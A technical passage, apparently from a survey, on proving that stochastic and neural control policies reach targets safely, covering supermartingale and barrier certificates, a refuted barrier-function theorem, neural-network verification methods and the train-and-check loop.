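| 2^s − 1 | at least 0.1 | 1,023 | at most 1 in 1,023 |
| 0.99h(s) + 0.01s | 0.004 | 3,551 | at most 1 in 3,551 |

The true figure is 1 in 3,587. The function h alone would give it exactly, but h does not fall on average, so it cannot prove that the walk ever stops. Adding a little of the first function makes the sum fall on average and barely loosens the bound. The choice of function can decide whether a policy passes. An engineer who requires a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would reject this walk on the second certificate and accept it on the third.

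The method in the first row searches for an RSM, which proves only that the system reaches its target, and then derives a safety bound from it. Žikelić and colleagues compared this method with a direct search for RASMs. The RSM method certified a probability of reaching the target safely of at least 83.4 percent on their two-dimensional system and 47.9 percent on the inverted pendulum, but it certified no bound on the collision-avoidance task. The RASM method certified 93.3, 92.1 and 90.4 percent on the same three tasks. Each method trained its own policy, so part of the gap may come from better policies rather than tighter proofs.

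Steep functions such as 2^(s−1) give good bounds but are awkward for neural networks. One way to address this is to use logarithmic RASMs, which work with the logarithm of V. Another is to use limits on how far V can move in one step. *Supermartingale Certificates for Quantitative Omega-regular Verification and Control* (Henzinger, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) builds on a safety bound of this type. If V starts at a negative value η, falls by at least ε per step on average while it is below zero, and always changes by an amount within a fixed interval of length M, then the probability that it ever reaches zero is at most exp(8ηε/M²). For the walk, V(s) = s − 10 has η = −9, ε = 0.4 and M = 2, which gives e^(−7.2), or about 1 in 1,340. (Strictly, the walk has to continue past 0 with the same odds, which can only raise its chance of reaching 10.) A linear function certified only 1 in 10 as a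 RASM, but here it gives a better bound than either power of two.

### What the different conditions assume

Cao and colleagues compare five proposed sets of conditions for reach-avoid certificates. All five are sound, but in general none is complete, even in the sense that a certificate exists whenever the reach-avoid property holds.

One version combines a safety function, which bounds the probability of leaving the safe set, with a ranking supermartingale (RSM), which shows that the system reaches its target. The safety function covers the entire future, including the time after arrival. Suppose a robot has to stay in a bounded region and Gaussian noise disturbs every step. An extreme disturbance will eventually push it out, so the probability of staying inside forever is zero. The certificate then gives no useful guarantee, even if most runs reach the target long before they leave the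 region.

A RASM avoids this problem because its proof stops at the target. But its definition assumes a set of states that the system cannot leave under any disturbance, and V is defined only on that set. If noise can push the state outside the set, the expected value of V at the next state is undefined. Cao and colleagues note that this can be fixed by also requiring V to be at least 1/(1 − ρ) everywhere outside the set, which in effect treats leaving as failure.

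Another condition needs neither assumption. It uses a function h that is bounded on the safe set, at least ρ at the initial states, at most 1 on the target and at most 0 outside the safe set. At every other state, h is at most λ times the average of h at the next state, for some λ below 1. Applying this inequality repeatedly along a run shows that h at the start is at most the probability of reaching the target safely, even when later arrivals count for less. Such a function always exists for a single starting state and any ρ strictly below the true probability. It is an open question whether one function and one λ always suffice for a whole set of starting states.

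A search may miss a certificate that exists because it looks among the wrong functions. Cao and colleagues searched for polynomials that satisfy the two-function conditions on a predator-prey model. They found none of degree 8 for a success probability of 0.60, but with degree 12 they certified 0.90 for the same system, so the first search failed because degree-8 polynomials were too limited.

### Tasks in temporal logic

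A reach-avoid task ends when the run reaches its target, but some tasks never end, and many depend on what has happened before. A standard way to handle these tasks is to add a finite automaton as memory. At each state of the run, the automaton reads which relevant facts hold, such as "in the conference room", and updates its own state. The system and the automaton together form a larger Markov chain, and the task becomes a requirement about which combined states the run visits infinitely often. Such an automaton exists for every formula of linear temporal logic, and for every specification in the wider ω-regular class.

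Abate, Giacobbe and Roy (2025), in *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates*, give the example of a gambler whose wealth goes up by 1 with probability 0.51 and down by 1 with probability 0.49. The wealth must eventually stay at 100 or more forever, without ever falling below 10. An automaton with three states can express this requirement. The first state means that the wealth is currently 100 or more, the second that it is below 100 but has never dropped below 10, and the third, which is permanent, that it has dropped below 10. A run succeeds if it visits the second and third states only finitely often.

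The general form of such a requirement is a Streett condition. It consists of pairs of sets (Aᵢ, Bᵢ), and for each pair the run must either visit Aᵢ finitely often or visit Bᵢ infinitely often. In the gambler's case there is one pair, and B is empty. A Streett supermartingale has one nonnegative function Vᵢ for each pair:

- At states in Aᵢ but not in Bᵢ, Vᵢ falls by at least c on average.
- At states in Bᵢ, Vᵢ may rise on average, by at most a fixed amount M.
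- At all other states, Vᵢ does not rise on average.

Suppose a run visited Aᵢ infinitely often but Bᵢ only finitely often. After the last visit to Bᵢ, Vᵢ could not rise on average, and it would have to fall by an average of c at each visit to Aᵢ. Since Vᵢ cannot become negative, such runs have probability zero.

These conditions prove that a task succeeds with probability 1. In 2025, Abate and colleagues extended them to other probabilities by adding a region I and a function V₀, which does not rise on average inside I and is at least 1 outside it. By the maximal inequality, a run from x₀ leaves I with probability at most V₀(x₀). The functions Vᵢ need to meet their conditions only inside I, where they prove that a run succeeds almost surely if it never leaves. The task therefore succeeds with probability at least 1 − V₀(x₀). A certificate for the opposite task gives an upper bound. For a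 gambler who starts with 50, the two certificates place the probability of success between 0.80 and 0.81.

In the same year, Henzinger and colleagues derived quantitative bounds for the same class of specifications, using instead a Büchi automaton that may make limited choices. They also use one function for safety and one for progress. Both functions must work with the same automaton choices, or the two proofs would describe different runs.

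### When a certificate must exist

Soundness gives no help to an engineer whose search keeps failing. That engineer wants to know whether a certificate exists at all.

Akshay and colleagues proved that, in a finite system, an RSM exists whenever the policy reaches its target with probability 1 from every state. The average arrival time is such an RSM, with c = 1. *Quantitative Supermartingale Certificates* adds a result for tasks whose probability of success is below 1. In a finite Markov chain, there is always a region I for which the probability of staying inside equals the probability of success, and a run that stays inside succeeds almost surely. With infinitely many states, including continuous ones, there is a region that makes the two probabilities arbitrarily close, though perhaps not equal.

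The proof uses the probability of eventual success from the run's current state, which tends to 1 along a successful run and to 0 along a failed one. Let I be the set of states where this probability is above some small threshold. A run that stays in I then succeeds almost surely, and lowering the threshold excludes fewer successful runs. In a finite chain, the threshold can be set below every positive success probability, so I excludes no successful runs. The corresponding V₀ is the exact probability of leaving I from each state, which is a value function in the reinforcement learning sense.

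The gambler example also illustrates the approximation. Suppose the wealth starts at 10 and the task is now to reach 0, which happens with probability (49/51)^10, or about 0.6703. Since the wealth drifts upwards, no RSM for reaching 0 exists on the full set of whole numbers. On a region from 0 to y − 1, the function y − s falls by 0.02 on average, which proves that the run either reaches 0 or leaves at the top. Abate and colleagues certify a probability of about 0.62 with y = 50, 0.66 with y = 100, and 0.6702 with y = 200.

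These results guarantee that a suitable region exists, but not that there are functions Vᵢ that prove success inside it. In an example from Abate and Ichtchenko (2026), a gambler starts with $1 and bets $1 at a time on a fair coin. The casino lends money without limit, but while the gambler is in debt, the coin is slightly biased against them. With probability 1, the gambler eventually falls into debt and never gets out. But because the coin is fair until then, the average time until the first debt is infinite. No nonnegative function can therefore fall by a fixed amount at every solvent state, so no Streett supermartingale exists even though the property holds.

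Abate and Ichtchenko divide the proof differently. One function shows that debt is an absorbing region, meaning that the probability of returning from it to solvency stays below some number less than 1. Another function shows that the gambler reaches debt with probability 1. This second function need only never rise on average and, at each solvent state, fall by a definite amount with a definite probability. The gambler's wealth plus one meets this condition, because it falls by 1 with probability 1/2. Since every visit to debt has at least a fixed chance of being permanent, the probability of returning to solvency infinitely many times is zero.

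With this division, Abate and Ichtchenko obtain the first real-valued certificates that are complete for all ω-regular properties on systems whose states can be listed, whether finite or infinite in number. If the property holds with probability 1, a certificate exists. If it holds with a lower probability, certificates can prove a bound as close to that probability as desired. The division and the safety part of the method are also complete on continuous state spaces. But the rules for proving arrival in a region are known to be complete only when the states can be listed, so the theorem does not yet guarantee a certificate for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

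Knowing that a certificate function exists also does not provide a way to find it. If the system, the policy and the certificate are polynomials of known degree, a decision procedure can in principle find the coefficients. Abate and colleagues warn that such procedures require so much computation that arbitrarily tight bounds are often impractical to obtain.

### A published guarantee that failed

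The proofs above work in discrete time, with steps of equal length. In continuous time, noise acts at every instant, and induction can fail in a way that is easy to miss. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) extended control barrier functions to this setting. Its "zero-control barrier function" h is nonnegative on the safe set, and the controller must keep the expected rate of change of h at or above −h wherever h is positive. The paper stated that, under this condition, a system that starts in the safe set stays there forever with probability 1. At least five later papers relied on this result.

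*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refuted the theorem that these functions guarantee safety with probability 1. Its counterexample is Brownian motion, which is pure noise with no drift. Let h(x) = x, so that the safe set is x ≥ 0. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which satisfies the theorem's condition that it be at least −h whenever h is positive. The theorem therefore implies that Brownian motion starting at x = 1 stays in the safe set with probability 1. But it crosses zero by time 1 with a probability of about 32 percent, and eventually with probability 1.

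Unlike the deterministic condition, this one restricts only the average change in h, and the noise can be as strong at the boundary as anywhere else.

The proof failed at an induction over time intervals. The intervals begin and end when h crosses a level θ, chosen between zero and the starting value of h, alternately downwards and upwards. The proof showed that a lower bound on h carries over from each interval to the next, but this covers all future time only if the crossing times go to infinity. Brownian motion crosses a level infinitely often immediately after first reaching it, so all the later crossing times coincide at one finite moment, and the induction doesn't get past that moment even after infinitely many steps.

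Part of the original theory survives. A *reciprocal* barrier function grows to infinity at the boundary of the safe set, and its expected rate of increase must stay below a limit. The original proof for these functions used the same induction. So and colleagues could neither repair it nor find a counterexample, so they proved by another method that these functions do guarantee safety with probability 1. For B = 1/h, the requirement becomes

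μ − σ²/h ≥ −h²α(h),

where μ is the expected rate of change of h, σ measures the noise in h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The new term σ²/h grows without limit as h approaches zero. Unless the noise fades near the boundary, the push away from it must therefore become infinitely strong. *Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) also notes that control inputs have to be unbounded there. No real motor can supply this.

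Even an unlimited push does not guarantee that the system stays away from the boundary. If μ/σ² grows like h^(−1/2) and the noise does not vanish, the system still reaches the boundary with positive probability. The ratio has to grow at least as fast as 1/(2h), as So and colleagues show.

With bounded controls, a realistic aim is to bound the probability of failure. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, propose a separate version of the zeroing function for this purpose. The refuted condition also supports a claim over a limited time. Suppose h is at most 1 on the safe set and zero on its boundary. Since h shrinks on average no faster than e^(−t), the product e^t h does not fall on average until the system leaves the safe set, when it reaches zero. Its average at time T is therefore at least h(x₀),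 but no more than e^T times the probability that the system is still safe. So the system stays safe until time T with probability at least h(x₀)e^(−T). From a state with h = 0.9, this lower bound is 0.81 for T = 0.1, but less than 1 percent for T = 5.

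## How is a neural certificate checked at every state?

Checking the random walk's certificate required computing one average at each of nine states. A robot's certificate must meet its conditions at uncountably many states, and both the certificate and the policy are usually neural networks. A network alternates linear maps with a fixed nonlinear function, the activation, which acts on each number separately. Each resulting number is the output of one neuron, and with a few hundred neurons the network's full formula is far too long to analyse by hand.

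To check a neural certificate at every state, a verifier has to draw conclusions about whole regions of states. It can pass the certificate's conditions to a general-purpose solver, check a grid of states and bound how much the values in those conditions can change between them, or compute bounds over a region and split the region where they are too loose. A certificate that passes any of these checks is proven to meet its conditions. If a check fails, the certificate may be wrong, or the method may have been too imprecise to verify it.

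### Searching for a counterexample with a solver

An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver takes a logical formula about numbers and either finds values that make it true or proves that none exist. The verifier gives the solver a formula that describes a violation of the certificate's conditions. For example, to prove that V = x² falls at every state except zero when the next state is x′ = 0.5x, the verifier uses the formula "x is not zero, and 0.25x² ≥ x²". The solver returns "unsatisfiable", which means that no real number x violates the condition.

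The most common activation, ReLU, outputs max(0, z) for an input z. In a formula, this becomes a choice between z ≥ 0 with output z and z ≤ 0 with output 0. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations of these choices. A good solver rules out many combinations at once, but a network with three layers of 128 neurons can have more than 10¹¹⁵ of them.

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) explains that what a solver's answer proves also depends on the arithmetic in the formula. If the dynamics are polynomial and the network uses ReLU, the solver Z3 can decide the formula exactly, so either answer is conclusive. Sines and exponentials require a solver such as dReal, which works with a numerical tolerance δ. If dReal returns "unsatisfiable", that still proves that no state violates the condition. Its other answer,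 "δ-satisfiable", means only that some state comes within δ of violating it. With δ = 0.001, the state x = 0.03 in the example above is that close, because 0.25x² is only 0.000675 below x². The verifier then has to report "unknown", even though the certificate is correct.

### Exact conditions for ReLU barrier certificates

A ReLU network is a linear function w·x + b wherever the same neurons are active, so the state space splits into regions with flat sides, each with its own w and b. This helps a verifier, but it complicates barrier certificates in continuous time because their condition uses the gradient, which does not exist where two regions meet. Some earlier verifiers treated the derivative of ReLU as a step function. Ren and colleagues object that this assumption is not rigorous enough to prove invariance, and they derive a condition that doesn't need it.

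Let dx/dt = f(x), let h be a network that is nonnegative on the set to certify, and let w be its gradient in a given linear region. The set is invariant if and only if w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every boundary state x, for every linear region that the boundary cuts through or follows along a face. On a crease, the inequality must hold for the linear pieces on both sides. The theorem assumes that h is zero exactly on the boundary and that the set has no parts without an interior, such as isolated points. The earlier example B = x³ failed because its slope vanished on the boundary. That cannot happen here, because a linear piece that crosses zero has a constant, nonzero slope.

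For example, h = 1 − |x| − |y| is a ReLU network, since |x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x). It is nonnegative on a diamond, and its linear regions are the four quadrants. If every state moves straight towards the centre, with dx/dt = −x and dy/dt = −y, then w·f equals |x| + |y|, which is 1 on all four edges, so the diamond is invariant. If the states rotate instead, with dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, then w·f in the first quadrant is x − y. At the boundary state (0.2, 0.8) this is −0.6, and the run through that state leaves the diamond. Because the condition is exact, failing it at this state means that h is not a valid certificate for the rotating system.

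To apply the condition, the algorithm takes one point on each side of the boundary and repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a linear region on the boundary. It then uses linear programs to find which faces of the region the boundary passes through, and crosses them into neighbouring regions until no new ones appear. This finds every region on the boundary if the boundary is connected. Within each region, the algorithm minimises w·f. For linear dynamics, a linear program does this exactly. For nonlinear dynamics, any negative value the optimiser finds refutes the certificate, but if it finds none, dReal must still prove that none exists.

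Ren and colleagues tested 24 certificates on four systems with two, three, four and six state variables. Their method found 17 certificates valid and the other seven invalid. They compared it with a 2023 method by Zhang and colleagues, which checks every combination of regions that meet at the boundary. If n regions share a point, the older method checks 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, while the new one examines at most n regions. The older method verified five certificates, all for the two-dimensional system, and otherwise returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. Those five results hold only if a nonlinear optimiser found the true minimum each time. On the smallest network for the two-dimensional system, the new method was about six times as fast.

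### From grid points to whole cells

For a random system, the condition contains an average over the noise, which is hard to write as a formula for a solver. The RASM method of Žikelić and colleagues uses a grid instead. Its successor, from *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024), also uses a grid.

The argument relies on Lipschitz constants. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most Lr, where distance is the sum of the absolute changes in all coordinates. The verifier covers the state space with box-shaped cells, each centred on a grid point x̃. Every state in a cell lies within a distance τ, called the mesh size, of that cell's grid point.

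Take any state x in the cell around x̃. The policy's actions at x and x̃ differ by at most L_π τ, where L_π is the policy's Lipschitz constant. The dynamics receive both the state and the action, so their inputs differ by at most (1 + L_π)τ. Under the same noise, the next states differ by at most L_f(1 + L_π)τ, and the values of the certificate V at those states by at most Kτ, where

K = L_V L_f (L_π + 1).

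At each grid point, the verifier checks that

E[V(x̃′)] < V_LB(x̃) − τK,

where x̃′ is the next state from x̃ and V_LB(x̃) is a lower bound on V over the whole cell. If this holds, then for every state x in the cell,

E[V(x′)] ≤ E[V(x̃′)] + τK < V_LB(x̃) ≤ V(x).

So V also falls on average at x. There are finitely many grid points, so the smallest gap between the two sides of the check is positive, and it serves as the decrease margin c. The verifier runs this check on every cell that extends outside the target and has a lower bound on V below 1/(1 − ρ). It checks the conditions at the initial and unsafe states using upper and lower bounds on V over the cells that touch those sets.

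The average is an integral over a neural network's output and rarely has a closed-form formula. The method assumes bounded noise, so the verifier can divide the noise's range into finitely many pieces. It multiplies the probability of each piece by an upper bound on V(x̃′) over that piece and adds up the results. The sum is never below the true average, so the check can safely use it.

Adding noise to the earlier one-number system gives x′ = 1.2x + u + w, with policy u = −0.7x and w uniform between −0.1 and 0.1. Let V = |x|. From the grid point 1, the next state is 0.5 + w, so V averages 0.5. If the noise range is split into four equal pieces, the largest values of V on the pieces are 0.45, 0.5, 0.55 and 0.6, and their average gives an upper bound of 0.525. The constants are L_V = 1, L_f = 1.2 and L_π = 0.7, so K = 2.04. V is at least 1 − τ on this cell, so the check is 0.525 < 1 − 3.04τ,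 which holds for τ below about 0.156.

With τ = 0.2 the check fails, although V falls on average at every state in the cell. It fails partly because K is too large. The policy counteracts the growth of the system, so moving x by 1 moves the next state by only 0.5, but the calculation of K adds the two effects together. Badings and colleagues use separate Lipschitz constants for the effects of the state and the action, which lowers K here to 1.2 + 0.7 = 1.9 but still doesn't account for the effects partly cancelling.

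When a check fails, the verifier tests whether the grid point itself violates the original condition. If it does, the certificate is wrong, and a finer grid would not change that. If it doesn't, the verifier divides the cell and checks the smaller ones, without rechecking cells that have already passed. If time runs out before the verifier reaches a decision, the certificate remains "unknown".

### Why high probabilities call for logarithms

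If D is the shortest distance between the initial and the unsafe states, a RASM has to rise from 1 or less to at least 1/(1 − ρ) over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least

(1/(1 − ρ) − 1) / D.

For ρ = 0.999999 and D = 1, this is 999,999. Since K is proportional to L_V, a certificate this steep needs an extremely fine grid.

Badings and colleagues train a network to represent the logarithm of a RASM instead. Their logarithmic RASM is at most 0 at the initial states and at least log(1/(1 − ρ)) at the unsafe ones. At the states where a RASM would have to fall on average, it satisfies

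log E[exp(V(x′))] ≤ V(x) − c.

The function exp(V) is then an ordinary RASM and proves the same probability. The smallest possible Lipschitz constant of V is now log(1/(1 − ρ))/D, which is 13.8 for the same ρ and D.

In the random walk, the certificate 2^(s−1) rises by 256 between states 9 and 10, while its logarithm rises by 0.69 from each state to the next. However, the new decrease condition is stricter than one on an ordinary average, because exponentiation gives more weight to upward moves. The logarithm falls by 0.28 per step on average, but the left side of the new condition is only 0.05 below V(s).

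The grid argument also changes. Moving within a cell changes V at the next state by at most τK, so it multiplies exp(V) by at most e^(τK). This factor comes out of the average, and the check becomes

log E[exp(V(x̃′))] < V_LB(x̃) − τK.

If the verifier applied the original argument to exp(V), it would have to use the much larger constant K/(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.9999, V_LB = 5 and τK = 0.02, the new check requires the average of exp(V) to be below e^4.98, or about 145.5, while the old one requires it to be below e⁵ − 200, or about −51.6, which is impossible because exp(V) is always positive. To reach the same threshold of 145.5, the old check would need a mesh more than 60 times finer in each dimension, which means at least 3,600 times as many cells in two dimensions.

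### Tighter Lipschitz constants for networks

Computing the smallest Lipschitz constant of a neural network is intractable in general, so verifiers use upper bounds. The standard bound multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a change in its input, as if every layer reached its worst case at once. Badings and colleagues give an example network with two hidden ReLU neurons, whose inputs are 4x₁ − x₂ and −x₁ + x₂. The network's output is the first neuron's output plus twice the second's. The first layer can amplify a change by at most 5 and the second by at most 2, so the standard bound is 10.

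But the factor of 5 comes mostly from the first neuron, whose output weight has magnitude only 1. If the bound weights each neuron by its effect on the output, a change in x₁ contributes at most 4 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 6. The bound can be tightened further with the identity max(0, z) = z/2 + |z|/2. The first half is linear, so opposing effects in successive layers can cancel, and the product of the two weight matrices amplifies a change by at most 2. The second half keeps the bound of 6. Averaging the two bounds gives 4, which is the true constant in this example.

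For the networks in the experiments, the calculation took about 0.2 seconds. LipBaB, a solver designed to find the exact constant, produced its first bound after 0.5 seconds. That bound was on average 40 percent larger, and LipBaB usually needed more than 100 seconds to find a bound smaller than the faster method's.

### What the logarithmic method certified

Badings and colleagues compared their full method with their own implementation of the RASM check by Žikelić and colleagues. The policy and the certificate each had three hidden layers of 128 neurons. They ran each test ten times with different random seeds and a 30-minute limit per run, and counted it as failed if three or more runs timed out. The table gives the highest probability that each method certified and the average time, which includes training the certificate and adjusting the policy but not training the initial policy.

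| System | State variables | Logarithmic method | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 99.9999% in 42 s | 99.9% in 699 s |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | 99.9999% in 175 s | none |
| Pendulum | 2 | 99.9999% in 137 s | 80% in 721 s |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 99.9999% in 137 s | 80% in 252 s |
| Triple integrator | 3 | 99.9999% in 454 s | none at 90% or above |
| Planar robot | 3 | 99.99% in 400 s | none |

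On the first system, the logarithmic method took about as long for a probability of 80 percent (47 seconds) as for one of 99.9999 percent.

The two improvements were tested separately and together. On the pendulum, logarithms alone reached 99.9999 percent in 218 seconds, while better Lipschitz constants alone reached only 90 percent. On the planar robot, neither improvement alone certified even 80 percent, and the combination failed at 99.9999 percent. In a preliminary test on a drone model with four state variables, the combination certified 99.99 percent within 90 minutes, but only for five of the ten seeds.

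These initial policies were trained with a penalty on large Lipschitz constants, which makes them easier to verify. Badings and colleagues also started from policies trained without this penalty by four standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Most tests still succeeded at 99.9999 percent, but no single setting of the training loss worked for all of them. One setting failed on several pendulum policies, and another worked on those but failed on some policies for collision avoidance and the harder linear layout. The method therefore does not depend on one training algorithm, but it needs tuning for each problem.

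### Bound propagation and branching

The verifier can also bound a network over a region without a Lipschitz constant. The simplest way is interval bound propagation, which Badings and colleagues use for V_LB. It starts with an interval for each input and computes, layer by layer, an interval that must contain each neuron's output. It is fast but does not account for how neurons depend on each other.

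For example, let B(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1) for x between 0 and 2. The first term lies between 0 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1, so interval propagation puts B between −1 and 2, although its true range is 0 to 1. Linear bound propagation instead bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of x. The first term is exactly x, and the second lies between 0 and 0.5x. B therefore lies between 0.5x and x, which proves that it is never negative.

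The upper bound is still 2, so a check that B never exceeds 1 would be inconclusive. Branching resolves this by splitting the region and bounding B on each part separately. Between 0 and 1, the second term is zero, so B equals x, and between 1 and 2, B equals 1. A single split at 1 therefore makes the bounds exact, and the check passes.

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, extend this method to control barrier functions in continuous time. Their condition contains the gradient of the network, the dynamics and the best available action. The gradient is a product of the derivatives of successive layers, so the verifier needs bounds on products. If a is at least a₀ and b is at least b₀, then (a − a₀)(b − b₀) cannot be negative, and therefore

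ab ≥ a₀b + ab₀ − a₀b₀.

The right side is linear in a and b. The verifier approximates the dynamics with a linear function that has a proven error bound. The best value of each control input is always at one of its two limits, so the verifier does not have to search between them.

The verifier combines all these bounds into one linear lower bound for the whole condition. The regions are simplices (triangles in two dimensions, tetrahedra in three), and a linear function on a simplex is smallest at a corner, so if the bound is nonnegative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the region. The verifier can also use upper bounds to prove that the region contains a violation. If neither test succeeds, it splits the simplex along its longest edge and tries again. Regions where the condition barely holds need the most splitting, and if it holds with equality somewhere, the splitting may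 never end.

Vertovec and colleagues compared the method with dReal on the same networks, which used smooth, S-shaped tanh activations. The method ran on a desktop computer with a modest graphics card. On two networks with two hidden layers of 64 neurons, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The method took 25 seconds on a third network of that size and 145 seconds on a larger one with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons. dReal timed out on both.

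### How cost grows with dimension

According to Badings and colleagues, SMT solvers do not scale to large networks, and grids and branching do not scale to many state variables. For example, if each state variable ranges from −1 to 1 and the mesh size is 0.01, a full grid needs 40,000 cells in two dimensions, 27 million in three and 25.6 billion in four. Each added dimension multiplies the count by a larger factor, because the cells must also become narrower to keep the *sum* of the coordinate changes below the mesh size. The experiments therefore started from coarser grids in higher dimensions, with mesh sizes of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.06, and refined them only where a check failed.

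Branching also avoids unnecessary small regions, but the number of regions can still be large. Vertovec and colleagues tested two systems with control inputs, one with two state variables and a cart-pole with four. One check took 5.9 seconds and used 4,608 regions, and the other took 36 minutes and used more than 3 million. The slower check was for the smaller network, which had two layers of 64 neurons, while the other network had a third layer of 8, so network size does not explain the difference.

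The exact method for ReLU networks doesn't use a grid, but its running time depends on how many linear regions the boundary crosses, which grows with the size of the network and the dimension of the system. For a single layer of 96 neurons, Ren and colleagues' method took five times as long on their three-dimensional system as on the two-dimensional one. On their six-dimensional system, checking a certificate with one layer of 20 neurons took 57 times as long as checking one with two layers of eight. The largest network they tried on that system had 24 hidden neurons. A standard quadrotor model has 12 state variables, twice as many as this six-dimensional system.

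## What does the train-and-check loop prove about its output?

In the usual design, a learner trains a policy network and a certificate network, a verifier accepts or rejects the pair, and the learner uses each rejection to improve its next attempt. Chang, Roohi and Gao built such a loop for deterministic systems in *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2019), and Žikelić and colleagues adapted it to stochastic systems. Mandal and colleagues have since applied the idea to reinforcement learning controllers for aerospace tasks such as two-dimensional spacecraft docking. In *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), Abate writes that training needs only samples of the system's behaviour, while the check uses full knowledge of the model.

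### The algorithm

The version by Žikelić and colleagues starts from a model of the dynamics and the noise, the initial, target and unsafe sets, and a required probability ρ. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Train a policy by ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 in the target, −1 in the unsafe set and 0 elsewhere. The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method that improves a policy in small steps.
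2. Lay a grid over the state space. Put the grid points in the initial set, those in the unsafe set and those outside the target into three training sets.
3. Train a certificate network on these points.
4. Run the verifier on the policy and the certificate. If it accepts, return both and stop.
5. If it rejects, add the states where the check failed to the training sets.
6. Train the certificate again, and the policy with it. Refine the grid and return to step 4.
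7. If the time limit expires first, return "Unknown".

To verify an existing policy without changing it, the user keeps its weights fixed in step 6.

Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) use a variant of this loop in *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*. They start one policy from reinforcement learning and another by imitating a conventional controller. They also add 20 slightly perturbed copies of each counterexample to a training set of 30,000, so that a single bad state has more influence on training.

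### The loss

Steps 3 and 6 minimise a loss with one penalty for each condition of a RASM. Žikelić and colleagues add up four terms:

- **Initial states:** the largest value of max(0, V(x) − 1) over the initial points.
- **Unsafe states:** the largest value of max(0, 1/(1 − ρ) − V(x)) over the unsafe points.
- **Decrease:** the average, over the points outside the target, of max(0, m(x) − V(x) + τK), where m(x) is the mean of V at N randomly sampled next states.
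- **Smoothness:** a penalty on each network whose Lipschitz constant exceeds a chosen threshold.

Each of the first three terms is zero when its condition holds at the training points. The loss uses the same allowance τK as the grid verifier, so training targets the stricter condition from the start. The constant K = L_V(L_f(L_π + 1) + 1) is slightly larger than the one given earlier because this verifier uses V at the grid point rather than a lower bound over the cell. Nonnegativity needs no penalty because the network's last layer outputs only positive numbers.

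The policy affects only the decrease and smoothness terms. The noisy one-number system x′ = 1.2x + u + w shows how the decrease term corrects the policy. With policy u = −kx, V = |x| and a mesh of τ = 0.05, the constant K is 2.2 + 1.2k. At x = 1 with k = 0.1, V averages 1.1 at the next state, and the penalty is 1.1 − 1 + 0.116 = 0.216. Increasing k lowers this penalty, so gradient descent, which moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, increases k. The penalty at x = 1 reaches zero at k ≈ 0.33, but just outside the target |x| ≤ 0.5, where V has less room to fall, it reaches zero only at k ≈ 0.48.

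If the policy stays fixed at k = 0.1, a run that starts at 2 moves to at least 2.1 and keeps growing. It never reaches the target, so no certificate exists, and the loop would keep training V until its time limit.

### The correctness theorem

Suppose the loop accepts a policy π and a function V for a probability ρ. Then, for every initial state, the probability in the model that π reaches the target without first entering the unsafe set is at least ρ.

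*Proof.* The loop accepts only if the verifier has accepted V for π. The verifier is sound, so V is a RASM for π. Any policy with a RASM for ρ meets the reach-avoid specification with probability at least ρ.

The proof does not depend on how the networks were trained. Poor weights or unrepresentative samples make the loop less likely to accept a policy, but any policy it accepts is correct. The theorem applies only if the verifier checked exactly the networks that the loop returns, so even one more training step on the policy leaves it without a proof.

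The loop's guarantee holds only if the program carries out the check described in the soundness proof. Žikelić and colleagues prove their verifier sound for the check described in their text, which requires the decrease inequality to hold at every grid point of every cell that contains a relevant state, including grid points inside the target. Their printed pseudocode looks for violations only at grid points outside the target where V is below 1/(1 − ρ). A program that followed the pseudocode literally could accept a function without covering some states near the edge of the target.

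A candidate with zero training loss can still fail the verifier, because the loss covers only finitely many states and estimates each average from samples. A valid certificate can also have a positive loss if the sampled next states happen to be unfavourable. For a candidate that passes the verifier and meets the smoothness thresholds, Žikelić and colleagues prove that the loss tends to zero as N grows. This result shows that the loss agrees with the check in the limit, but not that training ever finds such a candidate.

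### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the loop will accept anything, and a suitable policy may exist even when the loop returns "Unknown". The inverted pendulum in the experiments by Žikelić and colleagues is an example. With 100 PPO iterations of initial training, the loop certified the 92.1 percent reported earlier for this task.

The repair experiment described at the start used the same network size (two hidden layers of 128 neurons) and the same three-hour limit, but only 20 iterations of initial training. Repair succeeded within four rounds on the other two tasks, but on the pendulum the loop timed out after seven rounds, whether or not the policy was trainable. Networks of this size can therefore represent a suitable policy and certificate, but the second search failed to find them from a worse starting point. An engineer who saw only the "Unknown" result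 could not have known that such networks existed.

The theorem also guarantees nothing about reward. Žikelić and colleagues use no reward term in their loss after step 1, so the loop may accept a policy that reaches its target slowly or wastefully. Zhou and colleagues limit this by penalising the squared difference between the new policy's actions and those of the original controller. They tested their method on a platoon, a line of vehicles that follow a leader at controlled distances. Compared with the original reinforcement learning controller, the error in tracking the desired speed rose by 12 percent, while the average time to collision, a measure of safety margin, rose by 2 percent. A baseline that gave each vehicle its own certificate and ignored the other vehicles did worse on both measures, although its tracking error was only about 1 percent higher than that of the cooperative method.

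### When a search is bound to succeed

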